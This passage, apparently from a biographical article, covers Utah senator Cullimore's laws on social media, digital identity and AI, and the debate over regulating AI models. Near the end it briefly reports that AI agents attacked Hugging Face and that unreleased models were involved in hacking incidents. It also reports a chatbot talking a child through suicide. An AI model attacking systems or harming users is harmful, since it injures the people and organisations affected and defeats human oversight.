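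House Bill 311 also included a private right of action, which Cullimore's privacy act had ruled out. A family could sue for $2,500 per incident of harm or for actual damages, whichever was greater. If the child was under 16, the court would presume that the platform had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

Those rules were due to take effect on 1 March 2024 but never did. Cullimore was chief sponsor of a bill to postpone them, which the governor signed on 19 January, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 89 Social Media Modifications* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *Utah Social Media Regulation Act* (2024) lists both 2023 laws as repealed. Cullimore and Teuscher kept the same roles on another social media bill, which became law in March 2024, according to the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 464 Social Media Amendments* (2024).

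### Digital identity

A website that must check ages needs proof of age, but ordinary proof, such as a scanned driver's license, reveals much more than a person's age. Representative Paul Cutler, House sponsor of Cullimore's two digital identity bills, told Lennartz (*Proving Who You Are*, 2026) that the work began with the question of how to keep children off services they should not use.

Senate Bill 260, the Utah Legislature's *Individual Digital Identity Amendments* (2025), set principles for digital identity and ordered a study. It declared that the state does not establish a person's identity but may "recognize and endorse" it. Senate Bill 275, the Utah Legislature's *State-Endorsed Digital Identity Program Amendments* (2026), replaced the earlier bill's sections with a program. Both chambers passed it unanimously. "Digital identity is coming, regardless of whether we address it or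 not," Cullimore told a Senate committee, as Ruzanski reported in *Utah’s digital ID program, ‘digital bill of rights’ could lead the nation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union, which is often wary of digital IDs, supported the program.

The State of Utah's *Utah SB 275* (2026) sets out the main provisions for the digital ID. An applicant must live in Utah and be lawfully present in the United States. The state checks the applicant's identity, then vouches for their name, birth date, photograph and Utah address. The holder keeps the ID in a digital wallet, which can be an app or device of their choice, and decides which details to show. Someone buying beer could prove they are old enough without revealing their birth date, and the shop could verify the proof mathematically. The wallet logs what it has shared and with whom, and only the holder can read the log.

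Nobody has to get a digital ID, and public bodies may not favor people who have one or refuse service to those who use a physical card. The ID may not include any way for the issuing department to track where people use it. The state can revoke it only if someone has compromised it, if the state issued it by mistake or because of fraud, or if the holder asks. Wallet providers and businesses that check IDs need holders' consent to process their data, and owe them a "duty of loyalty", which forbids exploiting them or acting against their interests.

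These rules are stricter than those in Cullimore's 2022 act. Businesses that check an ID may process only the details they need, and the attorney general can act without waiting for a complaint or giving the business time to fix a violation. Individuals still cannot sue under the law. Its "bill of rights" bans state tracking "except as authorized by law", so a later Legislature could allow it. Legislative auditors must report by 31 October 2028 on whether the program has kept to its limits on tracking.

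## Artificial intelligence laws and his case for regulating use

Cullimore came to artificial intelligence through his work on privacy. At a 2023 panel, he suggested that the state might regulate disinformation that people create with AI and what AI companies do with people's data. He gave the example of a small startup whose AI model holds data on hundreds of thousands of people (Beal-Cvetko, 2023, *Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence*). His Consumer Privacy Act exempts companies with low revenue, so he was describing a gap in his own law. He said he did not have "the whole strategy yet". He also wanted a way to check where information came from and whether an AI had made it.

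In March 2024, Cullimore told a forum in Salt Lake City that government "got behind the ball" on online privacy and then on social media, according to *State leaders don't want to get 'behind the ball' on artificial intelligence* (Beal-Cvetko, 2024). He still thought it was good that government usually reacts to private innovation. The week before the forum, the governor had signed the AI Policy Act, which imposed few rules at first and set up an office to study the technology and propose further rules.

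### The AI Policy Act of 2024

The Senate voted 26–0 for the act on 13 February 2024, and the House voted 73–0 for it on 28 February, according to the Utah Legislature's official log, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). The act took effect on 1 May. Deseret News (2026) dates it to 2023, but Cullimore and Jefferson Moss, its House sponsor, were still gathering advice through their task force that year.

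The act's consumer rules cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce unscripted, humanlike output with little or no human oversight. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the act's enrolled text, required most businesses to tell customers they were dealing with an AI only if the customers asked. Press accounts sometimes left out that condition. People in occupations that the Department of Commerce licenses or certifies, such as nurses and psychologists, had a stricter duty. If they used AI to provide their services, they had to disclose it before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one. The Division of Consumer Protection could fine violators up to $2,500 per violation.

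A company also could not escape the state's consumer laws by blaming its AI. For example, a store could not defend itself by saying that its chatbot was what told a customer a refurbished laptop was new. But Utah's main consumer sales law lists such false claims as violations only if the seller makes them "knowingly or intentionally", so a store whose chatbot invented the claim might still argue that it knew nothing about it. The act does not settle whether that argument would succeed. Under the act, a person who uses generative AI to commit a crime, or intentionally prompts it to commit one, can be guilty of that crime.

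A less noticed clause amended the Consumer Privacy Act so that its protections don't cover synthetic data, which algorithms generate without including personal data. Companies can therefore train AI on such data without taking on duties to consumers under the act.

### The office, the laboratory and therapy chatbots

The act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the Department of Commerce. The office runs the Learning Laboratory, a research program in which it picks a subject, studies it with companies and academics, and reports to a legislative committee each year with any laws it recommends.

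A company in the laboratory can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which eases rules or penalties while the company tests an AI product. It must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. The agreement limits the test, for example to a certain number of users, and can lower fines or allow time to fix violations. The company must report any harm to consumers immediately, and the office can remove the company from the laboratory at any time for any reason. All laws that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still apply.

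The laboratory's first subject was AI in mental health care. Utah licenses therapists, but it was unclear which of a chatbot's activities would also need a license. At the office's launch in July 2024, Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, raised that question and the question of how to protect the intimate details that users tell a chatbot. The first company to apply for mitigation was ElizaChat, a startup in Lehi building an AI mental health service for young people. According to TechBuzz News, its chief executive, Dave Barney, said at the launch that sharing more with the state gave the company a better chance to shape policy, rather than the added restrictions he might have expected.

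In 2025 the Legislature passed House Bill 452, which sets rules for mental health chatbots. Pluribus News' *Q&A* called it the first law of its kind in the nation. The subject had gone from a list of questions to a statute in less than a year, which is what Cullimore had wanted from the office. Barney's remark also points to a risk in the method, because the companies that volunteer for the laboratory have a stake in the rules that result. The 2024 act also required the laboratory to encourage AI development in Utah, so the same program had to promote the industry and help decide how to regulate it.

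Cullimore was the Senate sponsor of the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which revised the program. The bill changed the wording of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) from encouraging development to encouraging "responsible deployment." The revised act requires the office to audit participants regularly. It also allows two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a company can now test under relaxed rules for up to three years. A new kind of agreement lets the state clarify how an existing law applies to a company's product without waiving that law.

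The office has also approved an agreement with a company exploring using AI to prescribe common medications. Cullimore said it had attracted an influx of businesses and called health care "ripe for disruption", according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state lawmakers, said Utah's act had inspired its own model AI act. ALEC (2024) especially liked that the Utah act put disclosure duties on those who use AI rather than on the original developer of a general-purpose model. Cullimore later used the same distinction to explain which state AI laws he opposed.

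### A narrower disclosure rule

Within a year of the act's passage, Cullimore decided that its disclosure rule went too far. He called it "a little broad" and too "onerous" for salons and barber shops, Sollitt reported in *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback 'onerous' AI regulation for these businesses*. Utah licenses hairdressers, so the stricter duty applied to a salon if its chatbot took part in a licensed service, such as advising a customer on hair color.

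His Senate Bill 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), kept the upfront duty for licensed occupations only where the interaction is "high-risk". That covers a chatbot that collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data. It also covers one that gives personal advice people could reasonably rely on for significant decisions, such as medical or legal advice. Here is how the two laws would apply to four chatbots:

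| Chatbot | 2024 act | Senate Bill 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Salon's, advising on hair color | Disclose at the start | Disclose if the customer clearly asks |
| Salon's, asking about scalp conditions | Disclose at the start | Probably still at the start, because it collects health data |
| Clinic's, asking about symptoms | Disclose at the start | Disclose at the start |
| Clothing store's, answering questions about sizes | Disclose if asked | Disclose if the customer clearly asks |

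A customer's question must now be "clear and unambiguous" to require an answer, so someone who types "who is this?" may not be entitled to one. The bill also protects any business from penalties over disclosure if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation. A salon owner who is unsure which questions count as high-risk can have the chatbot identify itself this way in every conversation.

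Such a notice costs very little, so it is unlikely to have been the burden Cullimore meant. The greater risk for a small shop was a $2,500 fine for each violation of a rule it didn't know existed.

The 2024 act had scheduled the chapter on the office and laboratory to expire on 1 May 2025. Cullimore's Senate Bill 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved that date to 1 July 2027, and SB226 made the same change. The state code still lists the 2027 date in the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025). The disclosure rules would remain in force because they are now in a separate chapter, according to UtahLexGraph's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators will have to act before July 2027 to keep the office, and Cullimore will have left the Legislature by then.

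### AI imitations of real people

In 2026 Cullimore's Senate Bill 256 addressed the deception he had warned about in 2023. It dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people. Until then, to win a defamation suit in Utah, a person whose reputation suffered from a deepfake generally had to prove a financial loss or show that someone had used their image commercially without consent.

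The bill gives people an exclusive right to their own image, which lasts until 70 years after death. If someone else uses a person's image without consent in a way that harms that person's reputation, the person can demand its removal and, if it is still up after 10 days, sue without proving a financial loss. The bill exempts news coverage, documentaries, scholarship, parody and satire. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church-backed A.I. bill would make it easier to sue* (2026) described these terms shortly before the final House vote. The bill became law and took effect on 6 May 2026, according to Ungovr, a site that tracks AI laws.

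The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Utah's largest faith, helped draft the bill. A fake video of a church leader could damage the faith's reputation without causing a loss a court could measure. Cullimore acknowledged the church's interest but said the bill would also help someone whose neighbor posted a damaging fake. He called the bill "new legal territory" and a good-faith effort to fill a gap in the law.

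Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute warned that powerful people could use the law to sue creators over weak claims, expecting the creators to settle because they could not afford a defense. The exemption for satire only partly addresses this concern, since a satirist may still have to pay a lawyer to prove that it applies. A creator can avoid a suit by taking the work down within the 10-day period, but that option could also lead people to remove lawful satire.

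### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a federal task force to challenge them in court and called for a national standard that would override state laws on the same subject, which is known as federal preemption.

Cullimore thought Utah had little to fear. He said Trump was looking at California, Colorado and New York, which wanted to "regulate the models of AI" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). By this he meant rules on how companies build and release AI systems. He thought such rules could stifle innovation and impose values that many Americans do not share. Utah instead regulated how businesses use AI with the public, which states have traditionally been free to do. He also argued that rules on use could help the industry, because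 companies invest more readily when they know what the law allows. He gave the therapy chatbots as an example.

Cullimore said that executive orders acting as legislation were "not proper" under any administration, and he worried about states keeping their power to regulate dealings between businesses and consumers. But the order called for federal legislation that would leave states free to protect children, among other things, which he said "seriously decreases my concerns".

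The line between regulating models and regulating uses is less clear than Cullimore suggested. One of his examples was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The law, as passed in 2024, bound developers, but it also bound businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. By his definition, the rules for those businesses regulate use. His own laws also regulate use, so his objection to those rules must rest on what they require.

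### House Bill 286

House Bill 286, introduced in January 2026 by Representative Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican who had worked at Google, soon tested the distinction in Utah. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish risk assessments and plans for safety and child protection, and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It would also have given legal protection to employees who raised safety concerns. The penalties ran up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026).

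Fiefia argued that competition had made safety an afterthought for AI companies, so the state needed a way to hold them to their own promises before another tragedy occurred. He told Deseret News that he had met parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots, and that a chatbot had talked one of those children through suicide.

He could also cite a January poll by Public Opinion Strategies, which found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill and 61% opposed Trump's order. Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which both campaign for AI safety laws, commissioned the poll, so it is weaker evidence than an independent survey. Most voters had probably never heard the case against the bill, either. Still, the bill would be popular even if actual support were much lower than the poll suggests.

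Cullimore replied that the state should have "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI". He feared that the bill would influence how companies build future models and could conflict with the intent of Trump's order. He did not rule out the bill, but said it needed work. He was more supportive of Fiefia's other bill, which regulated companion chatbots (those that simulate friendship or romance). He expected the Senate to support it as a consumer protection measure.

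Fiefia denied that HB286 would interfere with development. A developer could have built any model, as long as it published its plans and assessments and reported incidents. Cullimore's own laws also relied on disclosure, though by the businesses that use AI. Cullimore's concern is still understandable, because a company that must publish a risk assessment may change its model to make the assessment look better, which was part of what Fiefia wanted.

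### How the bill died

A House committee approved HB286 unanimously. On 12 February the White House sent Cullimore a one-sentence letter against it, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2026). The letter calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gives no reasons. A source told Axios that a White House official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

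The House then "circled" the bill, putting off the vote. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood some of the administration's concerns, especially about states making rules that touch on national security. Parents who had lost children to online harms called the bill "the bare minimum" and asked state leaders to revive it, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. The Butler Eagle (2026) reported that the bill "quickly died". Senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in the Republican primary, thought that was a good thing.

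Cullimore's role in this is unclear. His office did not answer Axios's questions, and he seems to have made no public comment on the letter. He had criticized the bill before the White House wrote to him, so the letter may not have changed his mind. The bill stalled in the House, where he had no vote, though House members may have expected his doubts to hurt its chances in the Senate.

The companion chatbot bill is a better test of what he would support because it regulated use. It would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and banned content that encouraged self-harm. The bill passed the House, and Cullimore predicted Senate support, but Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* does not list it among the bills that became law that year. This does not show that he opposed it.

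Near the end of the session, a reporter asked Cullimore whether the Legislature had done enough about AI. He compared the question to asking "have we done enough to regulate the internet?" He called the state's efforts "a work in progress" and said he expected new bills on the use of AI almost every year, according to the Davis Journal's *Has the legislature done enough to regulate AI* (2026).

### The task force and larger risks

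On 25 February 2026 the state named Cullimore to its Pro-Human AI Task Force, whose job is to advance a statewide plan for AI in areas such as education, jobs and public protection. Busse and Moss, who by then ran the governor's economic development office, co-chaired it, and Cullimore was the only sitting legislator. The task force's two core values are that people should guide AI and that AI should expand what people can do, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026).

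He told FOX 13 News that he wanted regulation to be "human first" and mentioned concerns about AI displacing workers. He had begun to rely on AI himself and noticed how quickly it became a habit. He feared that children who grew up relying on it would miss experiences they need for their development.

Cullimore's published comments do not appear to address whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The subject came up at a legislative hearing in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Zach Boyd, who runs the office that Cullimore's act created, said that AI far more capable than humans could be dangerous but that current systems did not pose "a real extinction level risk". Boyd did not recommend a state plan for such a risk (Beal-Cvetko, 2026, *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*).

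Boyd suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. Both ideas are close to HB286. He noted that the recent hacking incidents involved advanced models that the public could not use. This is a serious problem for Cullimore's approach, because rules on how businesses deal with consumers do not cover a model that causes harm before its release.

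Governor Cox asked Congress that same week to require safety reports and protect whistleblowers (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Such a federal law could be compatible with Cullimore's position, since much of his objection was to individual states setting rules for models that people use across the country.
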